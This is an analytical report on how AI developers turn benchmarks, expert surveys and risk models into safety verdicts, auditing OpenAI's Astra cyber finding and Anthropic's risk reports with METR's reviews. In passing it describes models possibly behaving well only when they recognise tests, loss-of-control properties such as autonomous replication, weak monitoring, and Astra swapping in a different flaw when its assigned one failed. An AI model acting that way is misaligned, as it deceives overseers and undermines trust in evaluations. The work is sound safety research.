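At the top level, OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity uses an "any" rule. A model can cross it either by developing exploits for many hardened systems without human help or by carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets. Below that, OpenAI combined benchmarks and expert assessments by overall judgement and published no pass marks or weights.

Most of the benchmarks test the skills an attack requires, not attacks on hardened real-world targets. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspects that exposure to old flaws inflated the score. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different one and used that. On an internal set of flaws disclosed after its training data ended, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6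 Sol, and it found two unknown flaws. It also solved 10 of 22 challenges based on software like that in OpenAI's internal systems, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The results closest to the definition came from tests that OpenAI's experts supervised without giving Astra any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

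This evidence could most easily have reversed the verdict. Without it, OpenAI would have had strong benchmark scores but little direct evidence that Astra could break into hardened systems by itself. If the experts had stopped after the first browser attack, they would not have shown that Astra could succeed against a fully protected target. "Cannot rule out" would still have been reasonable on the scores alone, as it was when OpenAI announced it in August from preliminary results.

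In outside testing by Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed all seven challenges at the hardest level, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. An "all" rule that required outside confirmation would therefore have blocked the Critical finding. But seven failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 35% on such targets, at 95% confidence, and OpenAI had already seen successes in its own testing.

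The finding also depends on generalizing from two demonstrations, on a browser and an operating system, to "many" critical systems. OpenAI could justify this as a precaution, since both are among the best-defended software in wide use. Someone who took "many" literally would want to see more targets, and the system card doesn't specify how many would be enough.

### Varying scales, weights and averages together

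Economists and statisticians faced the same problem when they began ranking countries on things like technological progress. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008. A composite indicator depends on at least three choices: how to put the component scores on a common scale (*normalisation*), how much weight to give each, and how to average them.

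In the handbook's method, analysts treat all three choices as uncertain at once. They list reasonable alternatives for each choice, draw many random combinations, and recalculate the ranking for each combination. They report each country's range of ranks and the average number of places countries move from the original ranking. Variance-based indices then show which choice causes most of the movement.

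The December 2025 ratings in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* are a composite indicator of this kind. SaferAI, a research group, scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria in four areas. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice for each criterion would score 54%.

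| Area | Median company | Best practices combined | Median as a share of best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 27% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% | 39% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% | 34% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 44% |

Normalisation alone changes which area looks weakest. On the original scale, the median company does worst at identifying risks and second best at governance. Relative to what companies have shown to be achievable, it does worst at governance and best at analysis.

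Two invented companies illustrate the effect on a ranking. Company A scores 30% on governance and 14% in each of the other three areas, while company B scores 16% in all four. The table varies the scale, the type of mean and the weight on governance, with the remaining weight shared equally among the other areas.

| Scale | Governance weight | Mean | A | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | Arithmetic | 18.0 | 16.0 | A |
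| Original | 25% | Geometric | 16.9 | 16.0 | A |
| Original | 15% | Arithmetic | 16.4 | 16.0 | A |
| Original | 15% | Geometric | 15.7 | 16.0 | B |
| Share of best | 25% | Arithmetic | 32.9 | 31.5 | A |
| Share of best | 25% | Geometric | 32.5 | 30.7 | A |
| Share of best | 15% | Arithmetic | 32.0 | 32.9 | B |
| Share of best | 15% | Geometric | 31.6 | 32.2 | B |

Starting from the first row, changing any one choice leaves A ahead, but B comes first in three of the eight combinations. The choice of weight explains 60% of the variance in which company comes first, the choices of scale and mean explain 7% each, and interactions among the three choices explain the rest.

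In the real ratings, the 12 companies are within 26 points of one another, and neighbours are 2.4 points apart on average. Many of the middle ranks could probably change in the same way. The gap between top and bottom is more secure. The 54% figure matches a plain average of the four area scores (75, 54, 47 and 39), so the areas appear to have equal weights. If so, the published totals imply that Anthropic would score at least 27% and Cohere at most 13% under any weights that give each area 20% or more.

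A ranking also can't show whether any company is good enough. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. If a regulator considered this essential and set a minimum of 25%, all 12 would fail, whatever their average score. The ratings measure written commitments, not their quality or whether companies keep them, and several companies have rewritten their policies since.

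### Combining judgements about evidence

Combining grades for the quality of evidence involves the same choices, but the numbers are harder to see. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of whether AI systems have properties that could let them escape human control. Three of the researchers independently graded each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered all of it, and would apply outside the laboratory. They chose from "reasonable", "caution" and "insufficient", and the majority determined the final grade.

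A single grade of "insufficient" makes a study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, a study with mostly "caution" grades makes the property "weakly" plausible or implausible, depending on what it found, and a study with mostly "reasonable" grades makes it "highly" plausible or implausible. The team then judged the balance of studies for each property. These labels describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not probabilities.

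How strictly raters grade can matter a great deal under such a rule. Suppose each rater independently has a 20% chance of grading a borderline study "insufficient" on each of the three questions.

| How the raters' grades combine | Chance that the study becomes "speculative" |
|---|---|
| Most generous rater decides | 2% |
| Majority decides | 28% |
| Strictest rater decides | 87% |

Uuk and colleagues tested how the strictness of their scoring affected their results. They rated situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible". Conservative scoring changed this to "highly implausible", and generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible". Stricter scoring probably produced a more confident verdict because the strongest study, which found evidence against situational awareness, kept its grade, while the weaker studies in favour lost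 theirs.

The overall verdict that loss of control is "weakly plausible" may be less secure than the grades it is based on. Six of the eight properties were graded weakly plausible, situational awareness was weakly implausible, and autonomous replication was speculative because the two studies of it had conflicting results. The review describes the properties as necessary for loss of control but doesn't model how they combine. If all eight are necessary, loss of control can be no more plausible than the least plausible property, so the verdict should be "weakly implausible". The "weakly plausible" verdict is reasonable if a few of the properties would be enough.

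A rule can also fail by requiring evidence that nobody can responsibly collect. No study in the review scored highly on whether its findings would apply outside the laboratory, and the researchers think a high score may be unachievable for the most dangerous properties. If so, a rule that required one would never produce a strong verdict of danger for those properties, however dangerous AI became. The systems under review date from mid-2025 or earlier, so even the best grades are weak evidence about current systems.

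### Multiplying guesses

Quantitative risk models combine evidence by multiplying estimates. Murray and colleagues, for example, multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chances of success and the damage. A *Monte Carlo* simulation repeats the multiplication thousands of times, each time using random values from the ranges that experts gave.

For a product, the natural way to divide up the uncertainty is on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. If the quantities are independent and each follows a bell curve on that scale, the share of variance due to each is:

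[ln(high/low)]² / sum of the same expression for all the quantities

The ranges below are made up, but they follow the pattern of disagreement among Murray and colleagues' experts.

| Quantity | 90% range | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 to 500 | 36% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 to 10 | 9% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% to 8% | 7% |
| Damage per success | $0.5 million to $20 million | 48% |

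The median harm is $57 million a year, with a 90% range from $4 million to $816 million. A capability test mostly helps estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. Knowing that chance exactly would reduce the ratio of the top of the range to the bottom only from 208 to 173. Guesses about attackers and damage account for 84% of the variance, and testing the model can't improve those guesses much.

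The verdict also depends on whether the median or the average is used to summarize harm. The average harm is $211 million, nearly four times the median, because a few very bad outcomes raise it. Only the median falls within a limit of $100 million a year. Risk thresholds usually limit expected harm, which is the average, so the verdict depends on the extreme values that experts know least about.

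Multiplication can also give a badly wrong result if the quantities depend on one another. Suppose half of attackers are skilled and succeed at each of five steps 90% of the time, while the others succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate per step is 50%, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. But the skilled half complete all five steps 59% of the time, so the true overall success rate is nearly 30%. A *Bayesian network*, a diagram that specifies how the probability of each event depends on others, avoids this mistake by including the attacker's skill as a common cause. But it needs more estimates, because each step requires separate probabilities for skilled and unskilled attackers.

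Relative estimates of harm depend less than absolute ones on the assumed number of attackers. If AI doubles the chance of success and changes nothing else, it doubles the expected harm, whether there are 20 attackers or 500. But a relative estimate alone can't show whether harm exceeds a limit stated in dollars or deaths, and it will be too low if AI also attracts new attackers.

The best defence of these models is that they make their guesses explicit, so people can dispute them. Anthropic calls the remaining risk from CB-1 capabilities "low, but still not negligible". Two readers could both agree with that phrase while imagining risks that differ a hundredfold. If a model assumes 100 attackers, a critic who expects 500 can multiply the harm by five and see whether the verdict changes. The critic can also find out whether the dispute is worth pursuing. In the example above, arguing about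 the chance of success before the damage per attack would waste time.

The usual objection is that a precise number looks more reliable than the guesses behind it, and that a developer can get below a limit by adjusting several of those guesses slightly. If the four original values were medians, doubling each would keep it within its range but raise the estimated harm sixteenfold. Developers can manipulate verbal judgements in the same way, and this is harder to detect. A developer that publishes the ranges as well as the result at least lets others repeat the calculation. If the limit were $1 billion in any one year, the example would support a verdict of "acceptable" with more than 95% confidence under its stated assumptions. If the limit were $100 million, it would not support a verdict either way, because the experts disagree too much about attackers and damage.

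## Auditing a published risk report with the seven-rule checklist

A developer's published risk report combines test scores, expert opinions and assumptions into a written argument. Sensitivity analysis covers only the parts of that argument that an analyst can write as a calculation, so it won't reveal that the developer asked too narrow a question or miscounted a survey. Sensitivity auditing also examines the rest of the argument.

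### Where the checklist came from

Andrea Saltelli, Silvio Funtowicz and colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing in 2013 for mathematical models that inform policy. They added it to sensitivity analysis because that analysis itself depends on choices about which inputs to treat as uncertain, how wide to make their ranges and how to measure importance. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) points out that people who dislike the result can contest those choices too, so a technical analysis rarely ends the argument once a regulator or the public gets involved.

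*When All Models Are Wrong*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares the method to a tax audit, since the auditor arrives after the modellers have finished and checks their work without trying to improve it. European Commission staff who estimate the costs and benefits of proposed policies learn how to apply the checklist. *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) adds that the Commission's 2021 guidelines for these estimates recommend the checklist, as does SAPEA, a network of European academies that advises on policy.

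In plain words, the seven rules are:

1. Check that the mathematics informs readers and isn't there to impress them.
2. Look for the assumptions, including those that nobody wrote down.
3. Check whether anyone has made the uncertainty look smaller or larger than it is.
4. Find the assumptions that could overturn the result before critics do.
5. Let outsiders follow the work and, if possible, repeat it.
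6. Make sure the calculation answers the right question, including for people who stand to lose from the decision.
7. Vary all the uncertain inputs together in a proper uncertainty and sensitivity analysis.

Lo Piano and colleagues applied the rules to PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, which ranked 79 countries in 2018. The organisers publish a standard error for each country's score, but it doesn't cover decisions about who takes the test. In earlier rounds, some countries excluded more than the organisers' limit of 5% of potential participants, such as recent immigrants and pupils with special needs. If a country excludes 6% of its pupils, and they would have scored 100 points below the rest, its average is 6 points too high, however small the standard error.

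That breaks rule 3. The audit also found failures under rule 4, because the organisers didn't respond to calls for tests of how far the rankings depend on their assumptions, and under rule 5, because outsiders lacked the data to run such tests. Lo Piano and colleagues suggest that an adequate analysis might lead to statements like "the rank of country X could vary between five and twenty".

### Scoring the pedigree of a number

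Auditors can examine a single important figure with NUSAP, an older scheme that Funtowicz and the philosopher Jerome Ravetz introduced in 1990. The name stands for five things that should be reported for a number: the *numeral* itself, its *unit*, its *spread* (the error range), an *assessment* of its reliability, and its *pedigree* (how it was produced).

Analysts often score pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria, such as how closely the measure matches what they want to know, how much data supports it, how sound the method is, and whether anyone has checked the result independently. A figure can have a narrow spread and a poor pedigree. For example, the average of 10,000 people's guesses about the number of terrorist groups working on biological weapons will have a small standard error but still be a guess. Lo Piano and colleagues consider the scores less important than the discussion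 needed to agree on them.

### Questions for a risk report

The table turns each rule into a question about a risk report or system card.

| Rule | Question | Evidence that would satisfy it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use of numbers | Could any of the published results have changed the verdict? | A statement, written before testing, of which results would do so | Many pages of scores, followed by a verdict that doesn't depend on them |
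| 2. Assumptions | What has to be true for the verdict to follow from the results? | A list of assumptions, with a reason for each | A proxy that nobody defends |
| 3. Uncertainty | Do the stated ranges cover all the serious doubts? | Error bars that include the choice of tasks and graders, and a count of missing results | "None" or "all", from a small sample |
| 4. Fragile assumptions | What is the smallest reasonable change that would reverse the verdict? | The verdict under each plausible alternative | An outside reviewer finds the reversal first |
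| 5. Transparency | Could an outsider recalculate the result? | Exact questions, raw counts, and a description of anything withheld | A summary that readers can't compare with the data |
| 6. Right question | Could the harm occur even if the answer is reassuring? | A risk model that includes partial capabilities and people outside the company | A careful answer to a narrower question |
| 7. Full analysis | Did the developer vary its choices together? | Results for combinations of choices | Changes to one choice at a time, or none |

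### An audit of Anthropic's February 2026 report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed the report's section on this risk and published two versions of its review in May. The original covers the text as METR received it. The update, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, assumes some corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

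Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. It treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so it considered the risk low in those fields too. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

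METR used its own grading scale, but an auditor could reasonably turn its findings into these grades:

| Rule | Original text | With the expected corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use of numbers | Partial | Partial |
| 2. Assumptions | Partial | Partial |
| 3. Uncertainty | Fail | Fail |
| 4. Fragile assumptions | Partial | Partial |
| 5. Transparency | Fail | Partial |
| 6. Right question | Fail | Fail |
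| 7. Full analysis | Fail | Fail |

**Use of numbers.** Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined", which makes the opinions of 16 of its own employees sound like a measurement. It didn't hide a weak argument behind complicated mathematics, though.

**Assumptions.** Anthropic was open about using AI research as a proxy for other fields, but gave no argument for doing so. If AI automated a dangerous part of biology before it automated AI research, the proxy would give no warning. METR thinks the assumption is probably correct and suggests supporting it by comparing AI with human experts in each field.

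**Uncertainty.** The lowest answer employees could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. If all 16 had put it at 45%, Anthropic could have published the same sentence, even though a 45% chance is not very low.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read at the start that the survey would help to rule ASL-4 (a stricter level in Anthropic's safety policy) out or in, then filled in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor issue and was more worried that people misjudge AI's effect on their work, as its 2025 trial of developers had shown.

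An auditor might score the pedigree of the survey result like this:

| Criterion | Score out of 4 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the thing of interest | 1 | Opinions about one junior job stand in for the risk from automated research in every field |
| Supporting data | 1 | There are 16 responses, with too little detail on how long each person had used the model |
| Method | 1 | The answer options were coarse, the wording was leading, and Anthropic questioned only some respondents further |
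| Independent check | 0 | In METR's trial, developers were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up |

**Fragile assumptions.** Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, which earns it some credit under this rule. It also contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

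METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But contacting only the people with worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring. If any of the other 11 had misread the question and given too reassuring an answer, nobody would have found out.

**Transparency.** One of the five employees never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic counted the missing answer as a negative one and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Readers couldn't have learned this from the public text. Anthropic also left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the scaffold, which made its employees seem to have ruled out more than they had.

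METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and considered the presentation of the evidence sufficient with those corrections, so a lenient auditor might give a pass. "Partial" seems fairer because much of the underlying evidence remained private, including the full survey and the follow-up exchanges.

**Right question.** Anthropic asked whether AI could fully automate research, but partial automation might be enough to cause the harm. METR gives the example of AI doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the overall direction. If choosing the direction takes a tenth of the working time, AI does everything else 20 times as fast, and computing power isn't a limit, research takes 0.1 + 0.9/20 = 0.145 of the time it used to, so it is 6.9 times as fast. No researcher's job has disappeared, so the answer to Anthropic's question would still be reassuring. The July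 2026 wording of Anthropic's threshold does cover this case, because a doubling in the pace of progress counts.

**Full analysis.** METR doesn't describe any test of how the survey result depends on Anthropic's counting method, but it gives enough detail to try one. The table shows whether the survey rules out the capability under each of two possible counting methods.

| Answers counted | Treatment of the missing answer | Any one employee can block a rule-out | A majority has to block it |
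|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Not applicable | Not ruled out (5 of 16) | Ruled out |
| After follow-up | Counted as negative | Ruled out (0 of 16) | Ruled out |
| After follow-up | Left out | Ruled out (0 of 15) | Ruled out |
| After follow-up | Initial answer kept | Not ruled out (1 of 16) | Ruled out |

The missing answer matters only if one dissenting employee is enough to block the verdict. The 50% cut-off could matter much more. If Anthropic had required every employee to put the chance below 10%, any of the "ruled out" results might have changed. The survey didn't include a question about that cut-off, so it can't show whether they would have.

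The two expected corrections would resolve two of the nine issues METR listed in its original review. Four significant issues would remain: the lack of an argument for the proxy, the coarse answer options, people's poor judgement of AI's effects, and the neglect of partial automation. For future surveys, METR recommends using neutral wording, surveying more people, and either adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents choose any percentage. It also suggests tracking measures that may give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs.

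### When the verdict is right but the evidence is weak

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. In its original review, METR explains that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the risk report. It agreed because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any key field.

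Some made-up numbers show how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. Suppose an auditor initially sees a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A survey like Anthropic's might give a reassuring result for 90% of harmless models and 60% of dangerous ones. A reassuring result then lowers the chance of danger only to 6.9%:

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.069

Suppose 95% of harmless models but only 5% of dangerous ones would go through months of public use without a worrying report. The same formula then gives 0.6%.

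A developer deciding whether to release a model can't draw on months of public use. If Anthropic had taken its correct verdict on Opus 4.6 as proof that the survey worked, it might have relied on a similar survey for a more dangerous model. METR's conclusion doesn't extend to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

The same thing happened with a different risk in Anthropic's next risk report, which was published on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low".

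The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument as eight numbered claims, which makes the assumptions easier to find. One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that runs through all its behaviour and is unknown to Anthropic. Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how Anthropic trained the models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic says each line of evidence shows that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

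Combining the four lines of evidence into "very unlikely" makes sense only if they are at least partly independent. If each has a 20% chance of missing the problem and they fail independently, all four miss it 0.16% of the time. If they always fail together, all four miss it 20% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges one possible common cause of failure, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Models that behave well only when they recognise a test could make both the tests of current models and the experience with earlier ones misleading.

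*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of this section in October. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

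How long a verdict holds depends on the reason for it. If Anthropic's training reliably prevented misalignment, a more capable model trained in the same way might also be safe. But if the models are safe because they can't do enough damage, each gain in capability weakens the argument. An auditor who recorded only that METR and Anthropic both said "low" would miss that they disagree about the reason.

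### Objections to the checklist

The rules are qualitative, so auditors will disagree about grades. No formula determines whether Anthropic's transparency deserved a "partial" or a "pass". Two auditors who picked from three grades at random would agree on about two of the seven rules, so agreement on three would mean little. Auditors should grade separately, give their reasons and publish both sets of grades. Some findings, such as Anthropic's counting a missing answer as a negative one, don't depend on the grades.

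Auditors can also have their own motives. Anyone who dislikes a verdict can find some assumption to attack, and Issues in Science and Technology acknowledges that opponents of a regulation could use audits to obstruct it. It argues that model developers should still work openly from the start, since protecting a model from scrutiny would be worse. Lo Piano and colleagues see some benefit in both sides using the checklist, because each then has to engage with the other's evidence instead of dismissing it.

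A developer could also turn the checklist into a formality by writing a paragraph for each rule and leaving the report's conclusions unchanged. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the August report, where he says Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. One remedy is to require the developer to state, next to each limitation, what the verdict would be if the worry were justified. For example, the developer would have to say whether the risk is still "low" if models do recognise most tests.

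Redaction is the hardest obstacle. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping information private: some could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are legitimate, but what a company withholds can change an auditor's conclusion. Examples missing from the public version of the August report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that heavy redactions made METR's November assessment of research speed harder to check.

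An auditor with private access can reduce the problem by grading the report twice, once on the public text and once on all the evidence. Readers then learn whether the withheld material makes the case stronger or weaker. METR already does part of this. It negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and its November assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Developers can also redact less. For example, they could publish the wording of a staff survey, which is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon or train a better model.

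In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection to auditing companies' claims. She argues that what companies say about the risk of losing control of AI is too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks outside investigators would do more good by producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and judge the investigators too. The checklist can expose a vague claim, but auditors need to run their own tests to supply the missing evidence, as METR did with Opus 4.6.

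### Who can audit, and with what access

Anyone can carry out part of an audit from a published report. How much more an auditor can check depends on access.

| Access | Who has had it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | Everyone | Checking the stated assumptions, the framing, and whether the published results support the verdict |
| Private documents and answers to questions | METR, for the February report | Finding missing results, leading questions and differences between the private and public evidence |
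| Access similar to an employee's | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Looking for evidence that the developer didn't think to include |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small field of specialised private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government bodies, such as AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Only a few developers take part, and they do so voluntarily, although the EU's Code of Practice requires outside assessors in some circumstances. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on what an outside assessment should cover, how to carry it out or how to disclose the results.

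To review the February report, a small METR team received a private supplement and could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. The review ran from 6 March to 27 April. Anthropic could have blocked its publication or redacted it, but did neither. Anthropic had the same powers over the October review, which METR describes as "relatively lightweight" because it used only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic again made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

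On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that six METR staff received company hardware, a workspace, and almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends this level of access for evaluators at all frontier developers. It also recommends that assessments run continuously, under terms agreed beforehand, and cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on them, and the models' alignment.

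Better access doesn't make an auditor independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

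METR's record counts somewhat against this criticism, since it found fault with Anthropic's evidence in both May and October, when Anthropic could have vetoed its reviews. But outsiders can't tell what a less closely connected auditor would have found. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested its own outside review of the August report, but according to Mowshowitz it had not.

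## From a fragile verdict to a decision

An auditor's job can end with showing that a verdict depends on how the answers were counted, but the developer still has to decide whether to add safeguards, delay the release or carry on. A verdict of "cannot rule out" describes the evidence but doesn't settle that decision. The developer also needs to know how likely it is that the model has crossed the threshold and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

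### How probable is probable enough?

Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. C_false is the cost of applying safeguards to a model that doesn't need them. C_miss is the extra harm from leaving them off a model that does, minus what they would have cost. The expected cost of a mistake is then:

- with safeguards: (1 − p) × C_false
- without safeguards: p × C_miss

Acting as if the model has crossed is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

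p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the bar is 1/21, or about 5%. It rises to 17% if a miss is five times as bad and falls to 1% if a miss is 100 times as bad.

To estimate p, an analyst has to weight each combination of settings by the probability that it matches reality, then add up the weights of the combinations that cross the threshold. People will disagree about the weights but may still agree on the decision. In METR's analysis of Claude Opus 4.6, the only results above 8 hours came from using all the tasks without correcting for noise. With a threshold of 8 hours and a cost ratio of 20, anyone who gives that pair of choices a weight of more than 5% should act.

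How probable it must be that a model has crossed the capability threshold before a safeguard is worthwhile depends on the safeguard. Suppose that either monitoring or halting the release would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model has crossed, and that monitoring costs $10 million and a halt $250 million whether it has or not. Monitoring is then worthwhile above a probability of 1%, and a halt above 25%. If the illustrative 7% and 65% from the AI research case were probabilities of a crossing, both would justify monitoring, but only 65% would justify a halt. A safeguard that attackers can often get round prevents less harm, so a higher probability is needed to justify it.

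### Who sets the costs?

Analysts can estimate how many people an attack might kill or how much revenue a delay would lose, but they can't calculate how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a given chance of those deaths. *The Threshold Problem* (Freese, 2026) calls this a political judgement because it determines who benefits from going ahead, who is harmed if going ahead was a mistake, and who gets to choose.

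A developer that bears only part of the harm from its model has less reason to add safeguards. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $210 million of harm if the model has crossed the threshold. A miss then costs a net $200 million, 20 times as much as a false alarm, so safeguards are worth adding if the probability that the model has crossed is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the developer pays the whole $10 million but would bear only a tenth of the harm, safeguards would save it just $21 million, so it would act only if that probability were above 10/21, or about 48%.

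False alarms can hurt the public too. OpenAI warned that its safeguards for Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. If defenders find fewer flaws as a result, a regulator that ignored this harm would set the threshold too low.

Competition also affects the calculation. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, adding safeguards to a second model prevents less harm. Google takes other public models into account when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised framework would let it consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. This reasoning can be correct for each company and still leave everyone worse off, because each model released without safeguards gives the next company a reason to omit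 them too. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any risk report that relies heavily on such an argument.

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should set the tolerable risk, and their argument applies equally to the cost ratio. Until regulators set it, developers should publish the ratio they use. A reader who thinks the ratio should be 100 instead of 20 can then work out whether the decision would change.

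### Setting an alert level

A verdict has to hold until the next test, so developers need to act before a model's measured score reaches the threshold. The gap between the score at which they act and the threshold should cover measurement error, progress before the next test, and better elicitation that someone may discover later.

For abilities that grow by doubling, such as time horizons, the alert level is:

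A = T / 2^(g + e + z × s)

T is the threshold, g is the expected progress before the next test, and e is the expected gain from later elicitation, both in doublings. The combined standard deviation of the three sources of uncertainty is s, and the cost ratio determines z. If errors follow a bell curve, a 4.8% chance of a crossing corresponds to z = 1.67.

Take a made-up threshold of 40 hours, with a doubling time of four months and a test every four months.

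| Source | Expected rise (doublings) | Standard deviation (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0 | 0.6 |
| Progress before the next test | 1 | 0.2 |
| Later gains in elicitation | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.5 | 0.7 |

If the sources are independent, their squared standard deviations add, so s = √(0.36 + 0.04 + 0.09) = 0.7. The alert level is 40 / 2^(1.5 + 1.67 × 0.7), or 6.3 hours, so a developer that waited for a measured 40 hours would act far too late.

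Testing every two months would raise the alert level to about 8.9 hours, even if s stayed the same. Halving the measurement error would raise it to only 8.2 hours, and might take four times as many tasks. Raising the cost ratio twentyfold, from 5 to 100, lowers the alert level only from 8.8 hours to 4.6, so people with very different views about that ratio could accept similar levels.

In October 2024, according to its policy's changelog, Anthropic replaced its fixed margin, a sixfold buffer, with informal estimates of future progress because the science of evaluation couldn't support a precise figure. It also lengthened one limit on the time between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left too little time to improve the tests. In the example above, that change would add 0.75 doublings of progress and lower the alert level by about 40%. Even perfect measurement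 wouldn't make up for that, so the extra time would have to improve elicitation as well.

When a model reaches an alert level, its developer should at least test it more deeply and prepare the safeguards. Google expects most of its response plans to centre on applying safeguards, and may test more often or adjust its alert levels if progress makes the buffer too small. The safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice must also allow for the risk that people will get round the safeguards, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

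### When every model passes the test

A test can rule out a capability only if models sometimes fail it. Suppose 99% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones pass a biology quiz, and an analyst starts with a 20% probability that a new model is dangerous. A pass raises this to 22%, while a failure lowers it to 2.4%, below the 5% bar. Once models stop failing, the quiz can no longer bring the probability below that bar, and the developer learns almost nothing from a pass.

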